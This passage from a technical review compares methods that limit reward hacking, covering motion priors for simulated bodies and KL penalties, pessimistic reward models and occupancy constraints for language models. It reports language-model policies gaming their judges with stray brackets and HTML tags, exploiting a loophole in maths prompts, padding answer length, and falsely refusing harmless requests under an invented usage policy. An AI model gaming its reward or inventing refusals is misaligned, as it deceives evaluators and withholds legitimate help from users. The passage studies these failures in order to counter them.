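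A policy trained on varied recordings may still learn only a few of the movements in them, a problem called mode collapse. Peng and colleagues note that the movements it ignores may serve the task better. *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality* (2025) traces mode collapse to mismatches between the task and the recordings, and proposes a style reward that uses the body's symmetry to counter it. It also criticises adversarial methods for assuming that recordings help or at least do no harm, when they can lower performance wherever the task and the style conflict.

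The front flip that became a forward shuffle had a different cause, because that test had no task reward and the policy was trained only on the style reward. The policy's average position error was 0.425 metres. Tracking the clip frame by frame reduced the error to 0.278 metres, which was still the largest of any motion that Peng and colleagues tried with tracking. The policy seems to have failed to find the flip by trial and error rather than hacked the reward, since a successful flip would presumably have earned more style reward than the shuffle. Still, the result shows that a style reward can produce unwanted behaviour even without a competing task reward.

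### When people judge the result

Designers care about more than a simulated body's energy use. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge movements directly. Their humanoid model, FB-CPR, trains without a specific task. It learns a large family of policies, each identified by a code, and a way to calculate which code suits a given reward. Someone can then specify a new reward and get a policy for it in seconds, with no further training.

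The motion data enters during this general training, as a penalty on the divergence

$$\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\pi(s,z)\,\|\,p_{\mathcal M}(s,z)\big)$$

where $p_\pi$ is the distribution of body states $s$ and codes $z$ that the policies produce, $p_{\mathcal M}$ is the corresponding distribution for the recordings, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The recordings are 8,902 clips of human movement, about 29 hours in total. As in AMP, a discriminator estimates how the policies' behaviour differs from the clips. However, FB-CPR turns the discriminator's output into the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. The penalty therefore has no ceiling, unlike AMP's loss of style reward. The discriminator also receives the code, so each policy has to resemble the clips that match its code rather than the recordings as a whole. Without the code as an input, the model reproduced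 specific clips less accurately, but it did about as well on tasks defined by a reward.

Tirinzoni and colleagues compared FB-CPR with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that they trained from scratch for each task without motion data. They used 45 tasks defined by a reward, such as jumping or moving forward, and 50 in which the humanoid had to reach a particular pose. On the reward tasks, TD3 earned 249.74 on average and FB-CPR 151.68, or 61% of TD3's reward when averaged task by task. A later version of FB-CPR with more than ten times as many parameters earned 179.94, or 72%. On the poses, TD3 succeeded 98% of the time, the original FB-CPR 48% and the larger version 66%.

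Fifty people then watched clips of TD3 and the original FB-CPR performing the same tasks. They judged whether each humanoid had done what the task required and which moved more naturally. They rated FB-CPR more human-like in 83% of the reward tasks and TD3 in 4%. For the poses, the figures were 69% and 6%, and they rated most of the rest equal.

The raters also judged that TD3 and FB-CPR succeeded about equally often on the reward tasks, even though TD3 earned far more reward. Much of TD3's extra reward evidently came from something that viewers did not regard as doing the task better. This resembles a mild case of reward hacking, with the raters' verdicts as the withheld measure. However, the verdicts were yes-or-no, so they can miss real differences in speed or height that a graded reward registers. On the poses, where success is easier to define, the raters largely agreed with the automatic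 measure. They credited TD3 with success in about 87% of cases and FB-CPR in about 54%, so FB-CPR did perform worse there.

The gap in reward reflects more than the effect of the motion data. TD3 was trained separately on every task, and Tirinzoni and colleagues reported the best of its five runs, while FB-CPR had no training on any of the tasks. A planning method that also had no task-specific training, but had privileged access to the simulator, earned 178.50, which suggests that the lack of such training explains a good part of the gap. Motion data may even have raised FB-CPR's reward, because models of this type tend to collapse onto a few policies that do poorly on most tasks when nothing guides them toward particular behaviours. Tirinzoni and colleagues found this with a simpler simulated walker.

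Tirinzoni and colleagues report that FB-CPR also struggles with tasks far from its motion data, such as moving on the ground, and sometimes falls or stands in unnatural ways.

### The trade between task and style

Comparing the same controller with and without a prior gives a better estimate of how much the prior reduces task performance. Zhang and colleagues did this for a humanoid robot that follows speed commands. They added an adversarial motion prior to two existing controllers, and trained their own controller with and without its frozen generator of walking poses. They measured the reward for matching the commanded speed and the distance between the distributions of joint angles in the robot's motion and in the human data.

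| Controller | Speed-matching reward | Distance from human joint angles |
|---|---|---|
| Existing controller A | 2.503 | 4.09 |
| Controller A with adversarial prior | 2.308 | 2.71 |
| Existing controller B | 2.590 | 3.12 |
| Controller B with adversarial prior | 2.297 | 2.09 |
| Their controller without the generator | 2.479 | 2.74 |
| Their controller with the generator | 2.449 | 0.93 |

The adversarial prior reduced the speed-matching reward by 8% for controller A and 11% for controller B, and cut the movement's distance from the human data by about a third. The frozen generator reduced that reward by only 1% and cut the distance by two thirds. Unlike the generator, an adversarial prior has no information about the speed command, so it scores a lifelike walk at the wrong speed as highly as one at the right speed.

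Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that using only part of the prior can help with the task. When they kept the reward for matching the generator's joint angles but dropped the one for key-point positions, the speed-matching reward rose to 2.579, higher than with no generator. Restoring the key-point reward brought the robot closer to human movement but lowered the speed-matching reward by 5%. They report single numbers without the spread between runs, so the smaller of these differences may be noise.

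Mu and colleagues compared priors on a wider range of tasks. The first three tasks below used recordings of running, and the last used the three seconds of walking, jogging and running.

| Task | Return with task reward alone | Return with adversarial prior | Return with SMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling in one direction while facing another | 0.901 | 0.634 | 0.914 |
| Reaching a location | 0.615 | 0.737 | 0.793 |
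| Dodging a ball | 0.277 | 0.233 | 0.733 |
| Matching a target speed | 0.905 | 0.904 | 0.918 |

On the first task, the adversarial prior reduced the policy's return by 30%. The policy trained with SMP lost no return, and it learned to jog backward and side-step when the commanded directions differed. How much return a policy loses by staying near the same recordings therefore depends heavily on the method used to keep it there.

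The ball-dodging results are more surprising. The ball flies at 20 to 25 metres per second from up to 10 metres away, so the character has less than half a second to react. If the ball hits the character, the episode ends and the character earns no more reward. The recordings contained no dodging, yet the policy trained with SMP learned to jump clear of the ball and earned far more reward than the policy trained on the task alone.

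Training without a prior thus gives a poor estimate of the best possible task performance. Mu and colleagues suggest that their prior steers early trial and error toward physically plausible movements, so the policy spends less time flailing. This would also explain why returns for reaching a location varied widely between runs when the policy was trained on the task reward alone. A prior makes some high-scoring behaviours less rewarding, but it can also make useful ones easier to find, and the measured change in task performance is the net result of both effects. Where the second effect is larger, the prior improves performance. Mu and colleagues tuned SMP's weights for individual tasks but kept the adversarial prior at equal weights throughout, so the comparison somewhat favours their method.

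Rough ground makes the conflict between task and style worse. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) describes an attempt to train a four-legged robot to cross obstacles using a full set of hand-written style terms and an adversarial prior based on recordings of animals on flat ground only. The combination never produced stable walking, and the problem was worst with recordings of trotting. According to the researchers, the discriminator favoured movements suited to flat ground, while the hand-written terms dictated how the feet should swing and land, and crossing an obstacle required departing from both. Because both constraints applied at once, we can't tell from this test how much each contributed.

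One response is to stop combining the two rewards. In *Generalizing from References using a Multi-Task Reference and Goal-Driven RL Framework*, Wang, Mungai and colleagues describe a persistent trade-off in which policies that track recordings tend to fail in new situations, while policies trained only on a task lose movement quality. They also note that small changes in when or how a body touches an object can cause large changes in its motion, which makes adversarial training harder.

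Their method therefore trains one policy on two kinds of episode. In some episodes, the humanoid earns reward for matching a recorded movement. In the others, it earns reward only for reaching a randomly chosen location, not for resembling the recordings. The policy receives its own state and the goal as input, but not the recorded poses, so it can't play back a clip. Training starts mostly with imitation and shifts toward the location task as the policy gets better at matching the recordings. A simulated force also helps hold the body up at first and then fades.

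Wang and colleagues report that the humanoid learned to walk, jump and climb around boxes with movements that looked natural and went beyond the recorded situations. The policy never has to give up style reward to earn task reward in the same episode, but this also means that no motion data penalises exploits in the location episodes. Movement there stays lifelike only if the policy carries over what it learned from imitation, helped by penalties on torque, jerky commands and joint limits.

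### Other explanations for the missing exploit

The robot dog experiment is the best evidence that motion data stops an exploit, but other features of the set-up made the exploit easier to stop. One was an upper limit on the task reward. If that reward ran from 0 to 1, its weight of 0.35 meant that even perfect speed tracking added only 0.35 per step. According to the estimate for an ideal discriminator, switching from perfect imitation to a movement absent from the recordings lowers the style reward by 0.75, or 0.49 after the weight of 0.65. No such movement could gain enough task reward to make up for that. A real discriminator is less reliable, but the weights strongly favoured the prior.

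The exploit also earned little extra reward. Judging by the average speeds at a commanded 1.6 metres per second, the violent vibrating gait earned about 0.99 on the speed part of the task reward, and the gait learned from the dog earned about 0.92. The prior therefore only had to outweigh a small difference in task reward. The test would have been harder if the exploit had earned several times as much as an ordinary gait, as it might with a reward for raw speed, but none of these studies tried that.

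Starting positions may have helped as well. Escontrela and colleagues started training episodes with the robot in poses and at speeds drawn at random from the dog recordings. A policy that begins in the middle of a trot encounters natural movement from its first step and may learn to continue it before it discovers vibration. They do not say whether the policy trained on the task reward alone started the same way. If it did not, some of the improvement may be due to the starting positions.

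Escontrela and colleagues also varied the simulated physics during training. They changed the ground friction between 0.35 and 1.65, the robot's mass by up to a kilogram and the strength of its motor response by up to 15%, and they gave the robot random pushes. An exploit that depends on one exact simulator setting is unlikely to keep working under these changes. If they varied the physics for all three policies, the variation was not enough to stop the vibration without the prior. It may still have removed subtler exploits that the prior would have missed.

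The hand-written penalties also stopped the vibration, but the motion prior saved the work of writing them and produced a more efficient gait. Policies that learn to stand up after a fall often use violent movements that work only in simulation, and researchers usually suppress these with carefully designed penalties. Mu and colleagues instead used only a reward for body height and their frozen prior, and their character got up from random fallen positions 99.8% of the time. They did not report a policy trained on this task without the prior, so it is unclear how bad the exploits would have been without it.

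Robotics teams often combine motion data with hand-written penalties. Zhang and colleagues kept their hand-written terms whether or not they used the generator. *T-GMP* (2026), which trains a humanoid to walk on varied terrain, combines an adversarial style reward with penalties that favour smooth, low-energy movement and a reward for good footholds. It reports that adding the style reward made training much less sensitive to the weights of the other terms. A designer who uses motion data this way still writes penalties but spends less time tuning them.

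Vibrating feet are also easy for a discriminator to detect, because its inputs include joint velocities and foot positions and no dog moves its legs that way. The experiment gives no information about exploits that look like recorded movement.

The recordings came from a dog. The discriminator works the same way whichever animal supplies the clips, so the result probably carries over to people. But a two-legged body is harder to keep upright, and human recordings fit a humanoid robot imperfectly too. The closest comparison with human data is FB-CPR against TD3, where the raters' verdicts were the withheld measure. FB-CPR and TD3 differed in training algorithm as well as motion data, so we can't attribute the more natural movement to the data alone.

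## Does a KL penalty stop language models from exploiting their reward?

A KL penalty often limits how badly a language model exploits its reward, but in some experiments the model exploited it anyway. It is less clear whether the penalty also raises the best true reward a model can reach. True reward usually rises early in training and falls later, so a penalty can look very useful at the end of a run just because it kept the policy from reaching the point where true reward falls. Stopping training at the peak might have worked as well. The studies disagree partly because some compare policies at the end of training and others compare them at equal distance from the reference model.

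### True reward and distance from the reference

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true reward changes with distance. Its policies were GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human examples of following instructions. A reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the gold model and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, then optimised policies against the proxies with PPO.

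The gold reward first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they fitted

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold reward since the start of training, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on, among other things, the size of the proxy model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $\ln d=a/b-1$. The formula then gives the same shape for any $a$ and $b$. If $x$ is the distance $d$ divided by its value at the peak, the gain is $x(1-\ln x)$ times the gain at the peak:

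| KL divergence, relative to its value at the peak | Gain in gold reward, relative to the peak |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 85% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 7.4 | 0 |
| 10 | −48% |

A policy that stops well short of the peak keeps most of the gain. Beyond about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak, the policy is worse than the one it started from, which meets Laidlaw and colleagues' strict definition of reward hacking. The formula is only a fit, and Gao and colleagues think it probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

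Most of their runs had no KL penalty. In a separate set, where the policy and the proxy each had 1.2 billion parameters, they varied the penalty's weight, β. All these runs followed the same curve of gold reward against divergence. The penalty only made the gold reward settle earlier, which they compare to early stopping. So β affects which row of the table the policy ends up in, but not the numbers in the rows.

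At any given divergence, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores than the unpenalised ones. This is expected, because the optimal policy under the penalty earns the most proxy reward possible at its divergence. But the gold reward did not measurably increase, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. A designer who looks only at the proxy score would therefore overestimate a penalised policy more than an unpenalised one at the same divergence.

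The penalty still has a use despite the early-stopping comparison. Without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Given the fitted curve, training for twice as long as it takes to reach the peak would lose about 40% of the gain, and training for a little under three times as long would lose all of it. With a penalty, the divergence levels off, so a designer who trains for too long loses less. But the designer still has to choose β without access to the gold reward, which is as hard as choosing when to stop.

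Gao and colleagues warn that their result on the penalty may be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how much the policy changes in each update, which slowed drift from the initial policy even in their runs without the penalty. This indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, and they do not know why.

### Training with and without the penalty

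Two later studies compared runs with and without the penalty and found large differences. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, judged each summary against one written by a person.

Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to follow instructions and to solve school mathematics problems from GSM8K. For instruction following, they used a reward model trained on the preferences of GPT-4.1 Nano, and GPT-4.1 Nano also judged the final answers against reference answers. For GSM8K, the true reward was accuracy on test problems. The proxy was either a program that checked the answer and its format, or a small language model that received the correct answer and scored each attempt from 1 to 5.

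The table gives win rates for summaries and instructions and accuracy for mathematics, all in percent.

| Task and proxy reward | Policy size (parameters) | Before reinforcement learning | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, reward model (Xu and colleagues) | 1B | 25.6 | 7.2 | 40.2 |
| Instructions, reward model (Ackermann and colleagues) | 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 |
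| Same | 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 |
| Same | 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 |
| Mathematics, language model judge (Ackermann and colleagues) | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 |
| Same | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 |
| Mathematics, program (Ackermann and colleagues) | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 |
| Same | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 |

The penalty helped in every case where the proxy was a neural network. In two of these cases, the unpenalised policy ended up far worse than before reinforcement learning. Ackermann and colleagues observed policies writing extra brackets and HTML tags, which raised the judge's scores without making the answers more correct. When a program checked the answers, the penalty didn't help, and it lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 8 points. This is consistent with developers dropping the penalty mainly for tasks with checkable answers.

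The largest gaps between penalised and unpenalised policies probably overstate what the penalty adds, because they compare policies at the end of training. By then, Xu and colleagues' unpenalised policy had diverged from the reference by 192.6 nats, about 21 times as much as the penalised one, at 9.2 nats. On the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, a policy with 21 times the divergence at the peak would be much worse than at the start. The unpenalised policy may have been about as good as the penalised one when it passed 9 nats, but Xu and colleagues do not report its quality then. For the mathematics judge, Ackermann and colleagues note that the unpenalised 0.5B policy's accuracy peaked early, so the final figures understate the best accuracy it reached.

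The instruction-following runs are a fairer test of the best reachable true reward. Ackermann and colleagues stopped all of them early, including the unpenalised ones, based on the win rate during training, and the penalty still added between 4 and 9 points. This is the best evidence here that a penalty can help beyond what early stopping achieves. But they also tuned the penalty weight for each model size, and the unpenalised runs had no such setting, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

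### Varying the weight

Trying several KL penalty weights gives more information than switching the penalty on and off. *ODIN* (2024) did this to study answers that grow longer without getting better. Human raters often prefer longer answers, reward models learn this preference, and policies then pad their answers. *ODIN* had language models compare each policy's answers with those of the supervised fine-tuned model, then plotted the resulting win score, which it used instead of a gold reward, against average answer length. At equal length, the policy with the higher score is better.

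Larger values of β prevented excessive growth in length, but they also kept the policy closer to the fine-tuned model, and its win score fell. Some of that fall may be due to the judges, which can also favour long answers. The penalty made little difference once the researchers also capped the reward at a fixed value (reward clipping). Limiting each PPO update more tightly improved the win score by about 2.5 points at comparable lengths. *ODIN* found no simple rule for tuning β together with the other settings.

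Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that the penalty had even less effect. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on general instructions, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that scored answers from 0 to 9. The judge had learned to score from gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model that also served as the gold judge. They tried penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All five policies showed similar reward hacking, with scores from the training judge rising while scores from the gold judge fell. (The paper says that policies earned high scores from the training judge when the weight was larger than 0.01. A heavier penalty should make high scores harder to earn, so the authors may have meant smaller.)

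Liu and colleagues' results probably differ from Ackermann and colleagues' partly because the two teams scaled the reward differently. Liu and colleagues used standard GRPO, sampling eight answers to each prompt and dividing the rewards by their standard deviation within the group. If the eight scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, a β of 0.1 deducts only about 0.02 of the judge's points per nat. The scores also tend to bunch together as the policy learns to earn the maximum, so the effective penalty can shrink when the policy is exploiting the judge most. Ackermann and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so their penalty did not shrink in this way.

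This explanation is untested, and the two studies also used different tasks, models and judges. Gao and colleagues found no benefit from the penalty in a comparison at equal divergence, which does not depend on the scale of the reward.

Liu and colleagues also found a problem with using a language model to measure true reward. They trained other policies with judges that write out their reasoning before giving a score. The gold judge's scores for these policies rose throughout training, but the policies were refusing harmless requests, inventing a usage policy that forbade them, and adding a note that the refusal was correct. For example, when asked for an essay on habits for success, one policy replied that its rules did not allow it to write essays. The gold judge gave this answer the top score of 9, even though the judge's instructions included rules against such tricks.

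These answers also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On the creative writing questions of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, it preferred the policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Studies that use a single language model as the stand-in for true reward may therefore miss hacking that also fools that model. Liu and colleagues ran these experiments without a KL penalty, so we don't know whether one would have prevented the fake refusals.

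### Delaying hacking and raising the peak

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, report both the peak and the later fall. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole that let the model earn the reward without solving the problem. They measured true reward on a version of the problems without the loophole. Every run used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001.

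| Method | Highest true reward | After 1 pass through the data | After 2 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Updates restricted to five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |

With the penalty alone, the policy learned within about 50 steps to earn nearly all the reward available through the loophole, and its true reward eventually fell to zero. The penalty was too weak to prevent this, but the paper does not test other weights.

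Ackermann and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with gradient regularisation, which delayed the collapse but barely raised the peak. The method penalises large training gradients, which occur when small changes to the network's weights would change the reward a lot. They argue that the proxy reward is often wrong where it is this sensitive, because the true reward should not differ much between nearly identical answers. To apply the penalty, the program computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference. In one of their set-ups, an update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the method added little to the total time.

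In their own experiments, gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty in every comparison. The 3B model's win rate on instructions was 59.2% with gradient regularisation and 52.8% with the penalty. The 1.5B model's accuracy with a language model judge was 67.8% and 55.5% respectively. Gradient regularisation also beat ordinary training when a program checked the answers, raising the 1.5B model's accuracy from 52.1% to 56.2%.

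The method may have failed in Deng and colleagues' experiment because of the kind of exploit involved. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could steer a policy toward a region where the proxy is flat but wrong. A loophole that reliably earns reward could be such a region, because small changes to the answer would not remove the reward. Ackermann and colleagues' mathematical argument also assumes that actions come from a normal distribution, as a simulated body's joint targets do, rather than from a vocabulary of words.

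The method that did hold up restricts how the network's weights can change. Deng and colleagues first trained the model briefly on clean examples with ordinary supervised learning and identified the main directions in which its weights moved. During reinforcement learning, they kept only the part of each update that lay along these directions. True reward stayed near its peak for two passes through the data instead of falling as it did with ordinary training, but the peak was only slightly higher. Deng and colleagues describe their workshop paper as preliminary, and they tested only one model and one loophole. The method also requires clean examples.

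Moving the reference during training raised the best true reward for some models. Ackermann and colleagues compared a fixed KL penalty with one that periodically reset the reference to the current policy. They used the same summarisation task as Xu and colleagues, but with a gold reward model as the judge. Resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% for a 1-billion-parameter model and from 54.1% to 70.2% for a 0.5-billion-parameter model. They made almost no difference for the largest Qwen2.5 model tested, which has 1.5 billion parameters (82.0% against 82.5%).

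No fixed weight did as well as the resets, so the final true reward depended on more than the strength of the penalty toward the original reference. This qualifies the early-stopping result, which Gao and colleagues obtained by varying only the weight. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the resets' advantage to the long stretch of training between them, during which the gradient shrinks and the reward model becomes more accurate on the policy's answers.

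Another alternative to the penalty is to repair the reward model. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned theirs to be pessimistic, giving low scores to answers whose quality the data cannot confirm. For each prompt, they sampled up to 64 answers from the supervised model and picked the one that the reward model scored highest. They then trained the reward model to lower that answer's score relative to an ordinary answer's. A second term kept the reward model's predictions in line with the human comparisons, to prevent it from lowering all scores indiscriminately.

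| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

With the pessimistic reward model, the policy did better without the penalty, although it ended up 114 nats from the reference. Distance from the reference is therefore not harmful in itself. Gao and colleagues similarly point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases divergence without changing either the proxy or the gold score. But the final win rate with the pessimistic model was 40.8%, hardly better than the 40.2% that the ordinary model achieved with the penalty.

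Xu and colleagues report a larger gain on film reviews, where the policy has to continue a review positively. The pessimistic method scored 98.3%, and PPO with the penalty scored 91.8%. The score is a language model's estimate of how likely the text is to be positive, and it does not measure whether the text makes sense. The gibberish that Ziegler and colleagues reported scored almost perfectly on a similar measure, so this gain is weaker evidence than the results on summaries.

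*ODIN* repaired its reward model in a more targeted way, by training it to produce one score that tracks answer length and another that is as uncorrelated with length as possible. It then used only the second score to train the policy. This gave better win scores at equal length than tuning the reinforcement learning settings, with less searching. Unlike a KL penalty, this method requires researchers to know in advance which flaw to remove.

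These experiments test summaries and mathematics answers, which are single replies. None involves writing software or using tools, the kinds of tasks GLM-4.5's developers trained on without the penalty. Deng and colleagues expect exploitation to get worse in longer tasks, because a model could earn undeserved reward through a series of actions instead of one shortcut. It is not yet known whether a KL penalty would help in such tasks.

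### The cost of staying close

A penalty also makes it harder for a policy to learn things the reference can't do. Xu and colleagues' pessimistic policy lost 4.8 points to the penalty, and accuracy on program-checked mathematics also fell. On those problems, the 0.5B model, which solved only 3% before reinforcement learning, lost about 8 points to the penalty, while the 1.5B model, which started at 37.5%, lost only half a point. Two models cannot establish a pattern, but a penalty should hurt performance more when the reference is worse, because good answers are rarer under a worse reference and the policy must diverge further to produce them.

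The reference model can also be weak in image generation. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, trained a model to follow prompts more exactly and to draw legible text. People usually run such models with classifier-free guidance, which computes the output with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. This makes images match their prompts better but takes extra computation, so many reinforcement learning methods train without it. A penalty toward the unguided model would then pull the policy toward worse images than users already get.

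The researchers instead penalised divergence from the guided version of the pretrained model. If the reward had no effect, this penalty would teach the policy to produce images as good as guided ones without the extra computation. They also adjusted the strength of the penalty according to the reward, so that the policy could learn quickly at first and exploit the reward model less later. They report competitive scores on the rewards used in training, and less reward hacking according to preference measures not used in training. This method needs a better version of the reference model, which classifier-free guidance easily provides for image models.

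## Which constraint works better on the same flawed reward?

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on the same flawed rewards with either a KL penalty on actions or a constraint on the states and actions a policy visits. The constraint led to more true reward in all four environments where the two methods differ. The margin was small in traffic control and large in insulin dosing, where the KL penalty did no better than the reference policy. The constraint uses a discriminator, as an adversarial motion prior does. However, none of the environments involves a walking body, and most of the reference policies come from scripts or models rather than recordings.

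### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy rests on its correlation with the true reward over the reference policy's behaviour, which they calculate as

$$r=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\tilde R-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right]$$

where $\tilde R$ is the proxy reward, $R$ is the true reward, $J(\pi,R)$ is the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns under $R$, and each σ is a standard deviation over the reference's behaviour. The average is over the reference's occupancy measure, $\mu_{\text{ref}}$. A reward qualifies if $r$ is above zero. Reward models can qualify too. If a model's mean squared error on the reference's behaviour is 10% of the true reward's variance, $r$ is at least 0.9. The definition sets no limit on errors outside that behaviour.

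Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the true reward of any policy π:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\ge\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

The left side is the gain in true reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations. The first term in the brackets is the gain in proxy reward, and the second grows with the χ² divergence between the two occupancy measures.

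The proof splits the proxy reward into a part that follows the true reward and an error. Over the reference's behaviour, the error averages zero and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. As the policy moves away from the reference, the average error can grow, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits it to $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the square root of the χ² divergence. Any gain in proxy reward beyond that limit must come from the true reward.

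Removing the constants leaves an objective that a program can optimise:

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})}\qquad\text{with}\qquad\lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

The correlation therefore determines the penalty weight λ. The table gives some values and the largest gain in true reward that the theorem can guarantee at a χ² divergence of 1. A policy reaches that divergence if it drops half of the reference's behaviour and does the rest twice as often.

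| Correlation r | Penalty weight λ, in standard deviations of the proxy | Largest guaranteed gain, in standard deviations of the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.82 |

Suppose $r$ is 0.9 and a policy at that divergence raises the proxy by 0.8 standard deviations. Its true reward must then rise by at least 0.40. If the policy raises the proxy by only 0.3, the lower bound is −0.15, so the true reward may fall.

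The theorem has three practical limitations. Calculating $r$ requires the true reward, which a designer does not have. The divergence is infinite if the policy ever does something that the reference never does. The theorem also guards against a loss but does not guarantee a gain. Laidlaw and colleagues construct examples in which a better policy exists, but the guaranteed gain is zero or less for every policy.

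Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider the guarantee weak because the method optimises one fixed proxy, and many true rewards could have the same correlation with it. They train the policy against the worst of these. Their limit is somewhat tighter, guaranteeing a gain of 0.46 instead of 0.40 in the example above. Their penalty is also heavier when the correlation is low, with a weight of 1.73 standard deviations of the proxy instead of 0.87 at an $r$ of 0.5. They report that their method achieves higher worst-case true reward than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in five environments, although theirs optimises for that measure.

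### Why a penalty on actions has no such guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that no comparable guarantee exists for penalties on action probabilities, whether they use KL, χ² or a similar divergence. Their counterexample has a good state and a bad state. The proxy reward is wrong about both, and an agent that moves to the bad state stays there. Two other states, where the proxy is right, keep the overall correlation positive.

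Suppose the reference policy leaves the good state 1% of the time at each step and another policy leaves it 2% of the time. The KL divergence between their actions is only 0.004 nats, but with a discount γ of 0.99, the good state's share of the time spent in these two states falls from a half to a third. With leaving chances of 0.1% and 0.2% and a γ of 0.999, the share falls by the same amount, but the divergence is ten times smaller. For any fixed weight on the average divergence per step, there is an environment where the gain in proxy reward outweighs the penalty and the true reward drops.

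The proof shows that for any fixed penalty formula, there is an environment where the penalty fails. It doesn't rule out choosing a weight that works in a particular environment, or raising the weight for longer episodes. By contrast, the weight in the χ² guarantee depends only on the proxy's standard deviation and its correlation with the true reward, and the guarantee holds for any episode length.

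### How the experiments applied each penalty

The KL penalty on actions needs only the two policies' probabilities, while the penalty on occupancy measures needs a discriminator. In each round of training, Laidlaw and colleagues run the current policy and the reference policy, and train the discriminator to tell their states and actions apart. Its output $\hat d$ estimates the log ratio of the two policies' occupancy measures. They then multiply the ratio, $e^{\hat d}$, by λ, divide it by the square root of the estimated χ² divergence, and subtract the result from the proxy reward.

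Unlike a motion prior, this method needs a reference policy that can act in the simulator, because the discriminator compares the learned policy with new episodes from the reference policy rather than stored recordings. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested a version whose discriminator sees only states, as in a motion prior. Their theorem still holds for this version if neither reward depends on the action.

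The exponential made training unstable, and numerical errors stopped the runs unless the penalty was capped at a fixed size. The penalty has no upper limit in theory, but the cap gave it one in practice, like the limit on AMP's style reward. Making the cap ten times larger or smaller changed the results little.

They tested the penalties in five environments:

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | Reference policy |
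|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Network imitating a standard formula for human driving |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health | Network imitating a hand-tuned controller |
| Pandemic policy | Omits the political cost of some decisions | Network imitating hand-written strategies and strategies that governments used |
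| Language model | Uses a reward model with 70 million parameters in place of one with 8 billion | Model with 1.4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on example answers |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | Also rewards standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered | Policy trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions added |

Of the references, only the pandemic strategies are partly a record of what people did. The driving formula is a set of equations written to describe human behaviour. None resembles motion capture.

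### Results on the same rewards

The table shows the true reward, where higher is better, as the median of five runs. Traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Training method | Traffic | Insulin | Pandemic | Language model | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
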